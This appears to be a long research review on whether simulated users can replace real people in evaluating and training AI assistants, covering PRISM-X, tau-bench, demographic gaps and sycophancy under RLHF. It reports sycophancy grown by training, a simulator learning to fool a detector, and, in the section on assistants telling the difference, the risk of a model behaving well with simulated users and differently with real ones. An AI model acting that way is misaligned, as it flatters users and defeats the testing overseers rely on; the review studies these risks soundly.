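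The 92% figure probably understates how much people had changed. People easily agree with their own words, especially when those words are as general as a wish for honest and neutral answers. When participants had the chance to edit their statements, 46.8% did. The edits averaged 121 characters, or around twenty words, in statements that were originally two to five sentences long, though Kirk and colleagues describe them as small. Only about a third of the original 1,500 participants took part again, and those who didn't may have changed more.

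Even so, these results count against the claim that preference records become outdated quickly. People's broad preferences seem to stay the same for at least two years, while a model can develop a new habit within a single training run. For a developer, the age of a two-year-old record therefore matters less than whether it contains the kinds of answer the new model gives.

PRISM-X can't show how much better fresh ratings would have been, because it tested whether the old ratings led to better results than a generic model. To measure how much the ratings' age mattered, Kirk and colleagues would have needed a fifth model, trained on ratings that the same people gave in 2025.

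## Whether simulated users behave like real ones

A developer who can't ask people for new ratings could ask simulated people instead. Kirk and colleagues tested this by repeating PRISM-X with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o received the participant's demographic details and their statements about their values and how an AI should behave. In one version, it read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

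### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Kirk and colleagues used the rankings to estimate each model's overall strength. The estimates from simulated participants had a correlation of 0.99 with those from real ones when the simulator read the human conversations, and 0.98 when it had its own conversations. But a high correlation is easier to get with only four models, and the simulator that read the human conversations put the top two in the wrong order.

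To compare individual rankings, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Suppose a participant ranks the models A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the simulator ranks them B, A, D, C. Four models make six pairs. The two rankings agree on four of them (A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D) and disagree on two (A against B and C against D). Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

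tau = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

The score is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random ones. People aren't perfectly consistent either, so Kirk and colleagues also compared each participant's ranking with their own ratings from the same session.

| What they compared with the person's ranking | Tau | Pairs in the same order (approx.) | Favourite model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
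| Random guesses | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Simulator, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Simulator, after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

A simulator can get the averages right without using any information about individuals. Suppose it picked each participant's favourite at random, in proportion to the shares that people gave the four models after one reply (31.8%, 28.5%, 22.0% and 17.7%). Its totals would match theirs, but it would pick the right favourite only about 26% of the time. GPT-4o, given a profile of each person and a full set of conversations, was right about six percentage points more often.

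Part of the problem was the order in which GPT-4o read the conversations. After holding its own conversations, it ranked the first-listed model best 44.9% of the time and the last-listed one 7.2%. Real participants ranked the model in each screen position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, so this bias favoured no model overall, but it made each ranking less reliable. A developer who always listed the new model first would get a badly misleading result.

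### Different conversations

The simulated participants also chose different topics from real people, favouring general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or events after GPT-4o's training data ended. Simulated conversations resembled one another much more than real ones did, especially on emotional wellbeing, the topic on which real people's conversations varied most.

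A language model scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits:

| Trait | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Seeking a relationship with it | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |

Kirk and colleagues then tested whether sycophancy on one side of a conversation predicted sycophancy in the other side's next message. In conversations with real people, it did in both directions. An extra point of sycophancy from the user predicted 0.15 points more in the model's next reply. With simulated users, an extra point predicted 0.08 points less. A developer who tested these models only on simulated users would conclude that they resist flattery, even though they tend to return it with real people.

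### Customers who make the job easy

If simulated users are this agreeable, they should be easier for an assistant to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. A person or a simulator plays the customer from written instructions, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the database. The agent, GPT-5.2, served 451 people and 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

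In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the customer, replied in full sentences, confirmed exactly what it wanted to return and thanked the agent. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Across the study, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Polite words appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. In another task, when the agent looked up the wrong flight booking, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add bags to that booking.

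Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100, covering how users write, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The index is fairly crude because it detects things like frustration by matching words.

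The ratings matter most if a developer wants to use simulated satisfaction as a reward. GPT-5.1's ratings for willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher than people's on a five-point scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the studies that found simulators too agreeable compared them with people role-playing as customers. Someone pretending to want a refund has less reason to get angry or give up than someone who is owed one. Zhou and colleagues also discarded human conversations that GPT-5 judged to be poor role-playing, which may have removed some of the most erratic behaviour. Both choices could have made the measured gap between simulated and real customers smaller than the true one.

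### Reactions to a bad assistant

A model in training makes mistakes, so a simulated user needs to react realistically to poor service. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) at Google collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. About one in five conversations used a version designed to misread requests and go off topic. People's average frustration score rose from 0.06 with the good recommender to 0.16 with the bad one, and their average satisfaction score fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

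Meshi and colleagues built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. One had only instructions, including one to quit if it felt too annoyed. Another was given three similar human conversations before each message, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. To test the last two in an unfamiliar situation, the researchers gave them data only from people who had used the good recommender, then had them talk to the bad one. Both expressed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The messages from the simulator with only instructions stayed polite and patient.

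This suggests that learned simulators can react sensibly to behaviour missing from their training data. The result covers only one kind of bad service, though, and the simulators may do worse with an assistant that is pleasant but wrong.

The study also showed that transcripts give a simulator little evidence about feelings that people keep to themselves. Shoppers rated their own satisfaction after each task, and other people then tried to judge it from the text. These readers' ratings correlated with the shoppers' at only 0.155 (Kendall's tau), and a Gemini judge did about as well, at 0.165. The judge and the readers agreed with each other much more, at 0.579. They seem to have relied on the same visible signs of satisfaction, which a simulator trained only on text can also learn, but which often differed from what the shopper felt.

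### Which people the simulators resemble

An average over all users can hide large differences between groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Most groups had around 40 people. The US participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands.

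They first ran every task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then chose three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%, which set the average simulated success rate at 50%. They define calibration error as the average gap, in percentage points, between the success rates with real and simulated customers at each level of difficulty. The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34.

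| Participants | Calibration error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulated customer predicted the average result for young speakers of Standard American English almost exactly. It was a worse stand-in for everyone else, and worst for Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English, and the difference grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, it succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with AAVE speakers, though there were only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group. The differences in success between countries were not statistically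 significant.

Some of the calibration error comes from the way Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the 0% group were probably easier than they looked. Even a second set of simulated runs would have shown some error. But this can't explain the differences between groups of users, because they all had tasks from the same set.

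Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated ones. The user was responsible for 62.2% of the failures in the real conversations and 40% in the simulated ones, through misunderstandings or partly followed instructions. The agent alone was responsible for 24.5% of the failures with real users and 48.9% with simulated ones. A developer who relied on the simulated failures would spend more effort on the agent's own errors and less on helping it recover when the user gets confused.

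The results may be uneven partly because models imitate their own style best. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared 100,000 simulated conversations with the WildChat originals. The simulations matched the originals more closely when the person wrote like the model. Assistants may work less well for people who write differently, and tests with simulated users may be less likely to show developers the problem.

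### How much of the variety is missing

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variety in real users' behavior 24 simulators could reproduce. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave each simulator the same goals as the real users. A language model described how each real or simulated user made requests, responded, gave background and expressed themselves. The researchers then sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one.

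Their main measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if each cluster is as common among simulated users as among real ones, and it rises as those frequencies differ more. They also compared real users with other real users who had similar goals, to see how low the divergence could realistically go.

| Users compared with the real ones | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
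| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, mixed at random | 0.226 | 0.459 |

UserLM scored best on writing, but it was trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the test data. Mixing two simulators helped only slightly. Many of the 24 simulators behaved alike, so a developer who uses several may get less variety than expected.

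As a simulated user on coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at asking for alternatives and rejecting proposed solutions. It didn't match the curt, authoritative style of many real users, and it added greetings and enthusiastic thanks that real users rarely gave.

Part of the gap may come from the assistants, since the real users had talked to GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, while the simulated ones talked to a much newer Qwen model. Real people might also have been more grateful to a better assistant. This wouldn't explain all the added pleasantries, because simulators were also too polite in τ-bench, where people and simulators talked to the same agent.

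### Predicting a shopper's next action

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of role-playing by using records of people shopping for themselves on Amazon, covering 31,865 sessions and 230,965 actions. At each step, a model received everything the shopper had seen and done in that session and had to predict the next click, search or exit.

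Among models given only instructions, DeepSeek-R1 did best, predicting 11.86% of actions correctly. A much smaller Qwen model, fine-tuned on real sessions with AI-written reasons for each action, reached 17.26%. On a separate set of sessions from 51 shoppers, GPT-4.1 scored 21.28% and the fine-tuned model 35.14%.

These figures are low partly because a prediction had to match the exact product or search phrase, and the models couldn't see the product pictures. Lu and colleagues had no measure comparable to the 0.57 in PRISM-X of how often shoppers would repeat their own choices, so it's unclear what a good score would be.

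Only 14% of the real sessions ended in a purchase, but models working from instructions bought far more often and kept going when people had closed the window. They also rarely corrected a search. When one shopper changed a search from "disney gift" to "disney gift card", the fine-tuned model predicted the new search, while Claude clicked on a gift card. Lu and colleagues think such simulators may already be useful for testing whether a website is usable, which depends on typical behaviour, but don't consider them reliable enough to compare two similar designs, where a small error could reverse the result.

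### How far newer simulators narrow the gap

Defenders of simulation can fairly object that many of these tests used old models with simple instructions. Kirk and colleagues call their own GPT-4o method "relatively naive". A developer could try to improve it with a newer model, better instructions or training on real users' messages, but the evidence for these three options differs a lot.

Using a newer model is the least effective way to make simulated users more realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' study, scores rose with general ability among OpenAI's models, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Wang and colleagues trained simulators to be indistinguishable from people. They found that GPT-5's imitations were not much more convincing than those of an eight-billion-parameter model that hadn't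 been trained for the task, because GPT-5 wrote long, cautious replies that sounded like an assistant's.

Giving simulated users better instructions has mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, which was an improvement, but it also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026) describes a simulated search user that averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real people. Telling it to be brief or showing it real examples changed the length of its messages, but its sessions were still easy to tell from real ones. Retraining the model removed this difference.

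Instructions worked better for a narrower problem in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026). Real users push back more when an assistant challenges an opinion they have stated, but the study's main GPT simulator reacted much less to being challenged. It mostly objected when the assistant was factually wrong, and sometimes even corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators were closer to real users. Showing the main simulator real examples didn't help, but instructions that limited its knowledge restored its reaction to being challenged. An assistant can't learn to respect someone's opinion from a simulated user that gives it up so easily.

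Training on real messages brings the largest improvement. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) began with a simulator fine-tuned on real messages from WildChat, then rewarded it for conveying the user's goal and for fooling a detector of simulated users. When they left the detector unchanged, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so they retrained the detector every 25 steps.

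The UserLM-2.0 paper counted a simulated conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the user's goal, ended properly, avoided obvious faults and fooled at least one of three detectors. The paper's simulator, UserLM-2.0, met this standard in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent model instructed to simulate a user, was good at conveying the goal but fooled a detector in only 10.2% of conversations.

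Phan and colleagues also found that Mimesis, their learned simulator, matched human conversations more closely than leading general models did. GPT-5.5 already scored 99.3 out of 100 for matching the person's profile, so most of the improvement came from when and how the simulated user revealed information.

Even a learned simulator can do badly outside the setting it was built for. HumanLM was among the best of the 24 simulators Mehri and colleagues compared on coding, but it had the lowest score of the 31 in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service study, at 46.9. Zhou and colleagues think small specialised models struggle to follow complicated role-playing instructions.

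Most of this progress is in how simulated users write and when they reveal information, which doesn't show whether their preferences match those of the people they represent. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o did badly at predicting which assistant a particular person would prefer. That test is closer to what value learning needs, and a more natural writing style won't necessarily improve the result.

### If the assistant can tell the difference

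In PRISM-X, the four assistants' replies to simulated users were 0.41 points more sycophantic, 0.85 points more specific and 1.25 points more opinionated on ten-point scales than their replies to real people. Kirk and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the way the simulated users talked. Because assistants respond differently to different messages, such a difference can occur without an assistant recognising the simulation or intending to deceive anyone.

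Differences between simulated and real users affect training as well as testing. If simulated users always write long, polite and complete requests, training mainly shapes how the assistant answers requests like those. The assistant gets little practice with someone who types four words and then complains, so it may treat that person much as it did before training.

A model that could recognise simulated users would raise a more serious concern, because it could behave well with them and differently with real users. Trained classifiers can detect simulated users. Mehri and colleagues trained a simple one for each simulator, and these distinguished real from simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy. Meshi and colleagues' trained detector was 99% accurate, and even a program that looked only at words and word pairs reached 92%. However, a Gemini model without special training got only 57%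 right, little better than guessing.

Better simulators would be harder to distinguish from real users. When Meshi and colleagues trained a detector only on the simulator that worked from instructions, it mistook 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations for human ones. But a detector trained on the fine-tuned simulator's conversations caught all of them. An assistant that trains against one simulator for thousands of conversations gets similar exposure to its habits, but training won't push the assistant to recognize them unless doing so earns a higher reward.

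If a developer keeps real people away from the model until release, tests with simulated users can't rule out such a difference in behaviour. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. This requires much less human contact than live training, but some people still have to talk to the model before release.

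## Whether training on simulated users helps real ones

An unrealistic simulated user might still be good practice for an assistant, much as a tennis player can improve against a ball machine. Researchers can find out by training an assistant on simulated users and then testing it with real people. Measures of realism are a poor substitute for this test. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into a simulator, such as an instruction to approve work that contained errors. Each of the four existing sets of measures they tried missed at least four of the faults, and some overall scores were higher when the simulator approved flawed work.

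### One assistant, several training partners

Suh and colleagues ran the most direct test. They started every training run from the same small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, and used the same judges, scoring rules and algorithm each time. Only the simulated user changed. A 14-billion-parameter model played it in four ways:

- **Instructed:** the model had only written instructions to act as a user.
- **Real openings:** the first message came from a real WildChat conversation, and the instructed model wrote the rest.
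- **Personas:** the model also received a persona drawn at random from a small pool.
- **Learned:** the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 269,000 WildChat conversations, and again took the first message from a real one.

They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants. Both assistants answered every message side by side, and the participant chose the better reply. The conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns.

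The assistant trained with the instructed simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training brought no measurable gain. The assistant had learned to do better with the simulator, where its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people didn't notice any benefit.

Training with the learned simulator produced a real but modest gain. The assistant trained this way won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the one trained on instructed users. Participants often found its writing more personal and natural, though some thought it too long.

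Participants didn't try the assistants trained with real openings or personas. The only evidence on those assistants comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks taken from WildChat conversations that the researchers had kept out of training. Each assistant writes one reply per task, and judge models check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

| Trained with | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained, WildBench | Win rate against untrained, people |
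|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Instructed simulator | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Learned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% | Not tested |

Most of the improvement among the role-played simulators came from using real openings. Personas added about one point, which is within the margin of error. This fits evidence from *AutoSim* that changing a simulated user's instructions alters the surface features of its messages more than its underlying behaviour.

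Both win rates that can be compared were higher on WildBench than with people, so the persona-trained assistant might also do worse with people than its 61.3% suggests. WildBench may especially overstate how much training with the learned simulator helps, because its tasks come from the same population of users that the simulator learned to imitate.

Suh and colleagues trained each assistant only once, and their confidence intervals don't account for random variation between training runs. But when they repeated the runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench.

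### Bigger simulators

A larger or newer model didn't make role-playing more useful. Assistants trained with personas played by Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, no significant change from 57.7%. Learned simulators did improve with size, and assistants trained against versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates its human data more closely.

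Two other experiments also suggest that a larger model is not necessarily better at playing the user in training. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes customer-service agents trained with a simulated customer of either 20 or 120 billion parameters. The agent trained with the larger model scored only 1.5 points higher on average, too small a difference to mean much when each agent was trained only once. Phan and colleagues trained agents against GPT-5.5 and against their own nine-billion-parameter learned simulator, and training against the small simulator worked better.

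The advantage of learned simulators can be much smaller, however. Naous and colleagues followed the same WildBench procedure with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, which met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a role-played simulator, and 40.6% after training with one fine-tuned on real messages. In the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues, which used real openings and an assistant of the same size, the figures after training were 37.8% and 42.9%, a gap of about five points instead of one. Naous and colleagues may have found a smaller gap because their simulators had only four billion parameters, and learned simulators seem to work better when they are larger. They didn't test their assistants with people either.

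### Which tasks benefit

The learned simulator's advantage over the instructed one varied greatly by task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing, 11.8 more in role-playing and 10.2 more in editing. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in maths and coding. They suggest that success there depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, and that practising with a more realistic user doesn't improve that ability. Success in creative writing depends much more on what the user wants.

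A robotics experiment in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) fits this pattern. A robot agent had to identify a target object and could ask the user for help. It completed 27 of 50 tasks with a person and 29 with a role-played user, even though the person's answers averaged 4.3 words and the simulator's 30.2. The extra failures with the person mostly occurred when a short answer didn't distinguish the target from similar objects. The user only had to supply a missing fact, which an unrealistic simulator can do well.

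### Meeting an unfamiliar simulator

Suh and colleagues also had each assistant talk to simulators it hadn't trained with. The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100. Some simulators are easier to satisfy than others, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained with instructed | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with learned |
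|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the learned simulator came first in every row, including those where another assistant was tested with the simulator it had trained with. Its lead was largest in the last row, which used a simulator trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer models. No assistant had trained with that simulator.

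Developers could use this kind of test as a cheap check before they recruit people. If an assistant does well with the simulator it trained with but much worse with others, it has probably learned that simulator's quirks. A good result is less informative, because the simulators may share faults and the judges here had also supplied the training reward.

### How errors build up over a conversation

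Suh and colleagues also found that the gap between the assistant trained with the learned simulator and the one trained with real openings grew during conversations with the learned simulator. Both assistants' scores fell in later turns, but the second assistant's fell faster. The gap stayed about the same when they talked to the role-played simulator. In the human study, people's preference for the assistant trained with the learned simulator also tended to grow with each turn, although the estimates for single turns are imprecise.

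Errors accumulate because every message becomes part of the conversation that follows. Suppose the opening message is real, and each later message has a 10% chance of being one that no real user would have written at that point. After the first such message, the assistant is practising in a conversation it would never have had with a person. The chance that this has happened by the user's message number t is

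1 − 0.9^(t − 1)

The chance that the conversation has become unrealistic is then 10% at the second message, 19% at the third, 34% at the fifth and 61% at the tenth. So a simulator that is right nine times out of ten produces mostly unrealistic conversations if they go on long enough. The true figures may be higher, because a learned simulator is less reliable in situations unlike its training data, so one odd message makes another more likely.

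Training the assistant can also make a simulator less accurate, because the assistant's replies change and the simulator has to react to answers that no person in its data ever received. The assistant may then learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Recorded preferences have the same weakness.

Suh and colleagues propose starting from partway through a real conversation and simulating only the next few messages. In the example above, a simulation of two messages would go wrong 19% of the time, no matter how long the real conversation before it was. But two messages may be too few to show the benefit of a clarifying question, so the assistant could fail to learn to ask one. Another remedy is to let people use the updated assistant from time to time and retrain the simulator on those conversations, though this brings back some human contact.

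### Doing without the simulator

The last row of the WildBench table comes from an appendix in which Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with no simulator. They cut WildChat conversations off after each user message, had the assistant write the next reply, and let the usual judges score it. Real people had written every user message, but the assistant never found out how anyone would respond to its own replies. (The scores came from judge models, so this was training on recorded conversations and not on recorded preferences.)

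On WildBench, this assistant beat all three assistants trained with role-played users, winning between 57.3% and 63.0% of comparisons. It tied with the assistant trained with the learned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons with a margin of error of 2.8 points. A developer who already has real conversations may therefore do better to train on them directly than to have a model act out a user.

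WildBench favours training on recordings, because both use a real conversation followed by one reply. It can't measure the benefit of asking a good question early on, since the conversation ends before the question helps. In full conversations with the five simulators, the assistant trained with the learned simulator scored between 0.9 and 2.2 points higher than the one trained on recordings. That comparison favours the assistant trained with the simulator, because only it had practised whole conversations with a simulated user. Participants never tried the assistant trained on recordings, so we don't know which assistant people would prefer.

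Suh and colleagues also didn't train an assistant with live people. Their experiment therefore shows that training with a learned simulator works better than training with an instructed one, but it doesn't show how much an assistant loses by training with a simulator instead of people. If live training would have produced a 60% win rate, the loss is trivial, but if it would have produced 80%, the learned simulator achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

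### Why CollabLLM's users benefited

The failure of the instructed simulator is surprising because CollabLLM trained with one and people liked the result. The wording of the instructions can't explain the difference, since Suh and colleagues copied it from Wu and colleagues. They also used the same three kinds of writing task.

The reward is a more likely explanation. For document editing, Wu and colleagues gave each simulated user a published article as its goal, and part of the reward measured how closely the finished text matched that article. CollabLLM's training therefore included specific examples of what people had written. Suh and colleagues gave each simulated user a short summary of what someone had wanted and relied on judges for the rest. CollabLLM's training also closely resembled what participants later did, and its reward explicitly favoured interactive replies.

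The two studies also measured success differently. CollabLLM's participants used one assistant throughout and then rated it. In the later study, people chose between two replies at every turn, and a clarifying question can look like a delay next to a finished draft. Because the conversation continued from the chosen reply, an assistant could follow through on its approach only if people kept choosing its replies. This design may have hidden some of the benefit of training, perhaps for both trained assistants.

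CollabLLM's assistant was also larger, with eight billion parameters instead of three billion, and may have learned more from the same kind of practice. Its simulator, GPT-4o-mini, may have been stronger too, but the results on size make this explanation less convincing. A useful next experiment would combine CollabLLM's reward with a learned simulator and test the assistant both ways.

### Older evidence from a cooking game

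Researchers studying cooperative games ran into a similar problem before chatbots were common. Programs had become excellent at competitive games such as Go by playing against copies of themselves. An opponent's mistake only helps the program in those games, but a partner's mistake in a cooperative game hurts both players, especially if the program's strategy depends on perfect play.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether training with a simulated human helps an agent work with real people. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and deliver as much soup as they can. They trained some agents with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents, and others with a model that imitated recorded human players. Sixty people then each played with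 one type of agent in five kitchen layouts. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. They scored highest in three layouts and about the same as the best of the other agents in the remaining two.

Agents that had trained with copies of themselves learned habits that failed with people. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk round in a particular direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

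Training with a simulated person helped less when the partner was a real person than when it was simulated. Carroll and colleagues think this was because real people learned to work around a partner that didn't adapt to them, which the simulated person couldn't do. Real users may also compensate for a badly trained assistant, for instance by learning how to phrase their requests.

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results with no human data. They trained 32 agents separately and saved three copies of each: one before training, one halfway to its final score, and one fully trained. They then trained a new agent to play with all 96 copies. The 114 people who played with this agent and other agents scored higher with it than with one trained with a model of human players, and they preferred it as a partner.

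Most of the improvement came from variety in skill. Without the less-trained copies, the agent's average with a simulated human fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7. Separate training also mattered, because agents that train together tend to settle into the same habits. This may be why the population in the 2019 experiment helped so little.

But the rival trained on human data had very little of it, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data for its training partner. Their result shows that a lot of variety can beat a small amount of human data, but a richer set of recordings might have changed the outcome. Network design can matter too. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) built agents that could relate features of their possible actions to features of what they observed, and these agents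 also coordinated with people without training on human data.

### Human data or variety

The chatbot results fit either explanation, because a learned simulator is probably both more human and more varied than a role-played one. Using personas to add variety without human data achieved little, but this was a weak test, because one model acting out a handful of descriptions offers far less variety than 96 partners with different skills and habits.

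A more important difference is that both cooks have the same goal, which the game scores, so partners vary only in how they play. Chatbot users also vary in what they want, and an assistant can't learn which of two drafts a particular person would prefer by practicing with a wider range of artificial users. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't teach an agent to infer people's preferences. Varied artificial users could probably replace a good deal of the human data needed to teach an assistant to cope with terse, confused or contrary users, but people would still have to provide the data on what those users consider a good answer.

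## Which sources of feedback make models sycophantic

Users judge an answer partly by whether it tells them they are right, so an assistant that learns from their judgements can learn to flatter them. There are two rival explanations of how this happens. The first is that a model trained on indirect data, such as old ratings or a reward model's predictions, learns a crude rule that agreement is good, which contact with real users would correct. The second is that live approval teaches the model to flatter, because the person it flatters is also the person who rewards it. Keeping a model away from people would make sycophancy worse under the first explanation and reduce it under the second.

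### What an old record taught

The case against recorded preferences goes back to 2023, when Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. According to a summary in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), they found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

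PRISM-X gives an idea of what training on such a record does. Participants compared models trained on ratings they had given two years earlier. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' replies from 1 to 10 on four traits, including relationship-seeking, which meant acting as a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. They then estimated how many points each trait added to a participant's 100-point rating, holding reply length and the other traits constant.

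| Trait | Change after training | Rating points per extra point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No significant effect | – |

The last column roughly estimates how much each trait contributed to the trained models' ratings. On average, these models beat the generic one by 5.1 points. By these estimates, the extra sycophancy accounts for about a fifth of that lead and the extra relationship-seeking for about a seventh. Specificity, which most people would call an improvement, accounts for more than both combined.

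These shares could easily be wrong. Kirk and colleagues seem to have measured the trait changes against both models that had no PRISM training, the generic one and the less popular prompted one. The trained models lead the average of those two by 6.9 points, which reduces sycophancy's share to about a sixth. The rating effects are also correlations. Someone enjoying a conversation may write more warmly, and the model may then reply more warmly, so some of the 2.25 points could arise because people's liking for a model makes it more flattering. The scores also depend on what GPT-5.4 classifies as flattery.

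Training on a fixed dataset made the models more sycophantic even though no live user took part, so sycophancy does not require live approval during training. The starting model had already been through Meta's own preference training, and this increase came on top of any effect of that training.

But this doesn't mean that indirectness causes sycophancy. PRISM's ratings were about as direct as ratings can be, because participants scored the replies as soon as they had read them. The dataset only stored that approval until it was used in training.

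### When training amplifies agreement

Raters who like agreement don't always produce a more sycophantic model. Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when they do. They use a narrower definition than Kirk and colleagues, counting an answer as sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief that the user has revealed. Let a be the share of the reference model's answers that do this. For every answer, calculate exp(r / β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the brake in RLHF. Call the average of this quantity M₁ for the agreeing answers and M₀ for the correcting ones. If training finds the best possible policy, the share of agreeing answers changes by

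a · (1 − a) · (M₁ − M₀) / ( a · M₁ + (1 − a) · M₀ )
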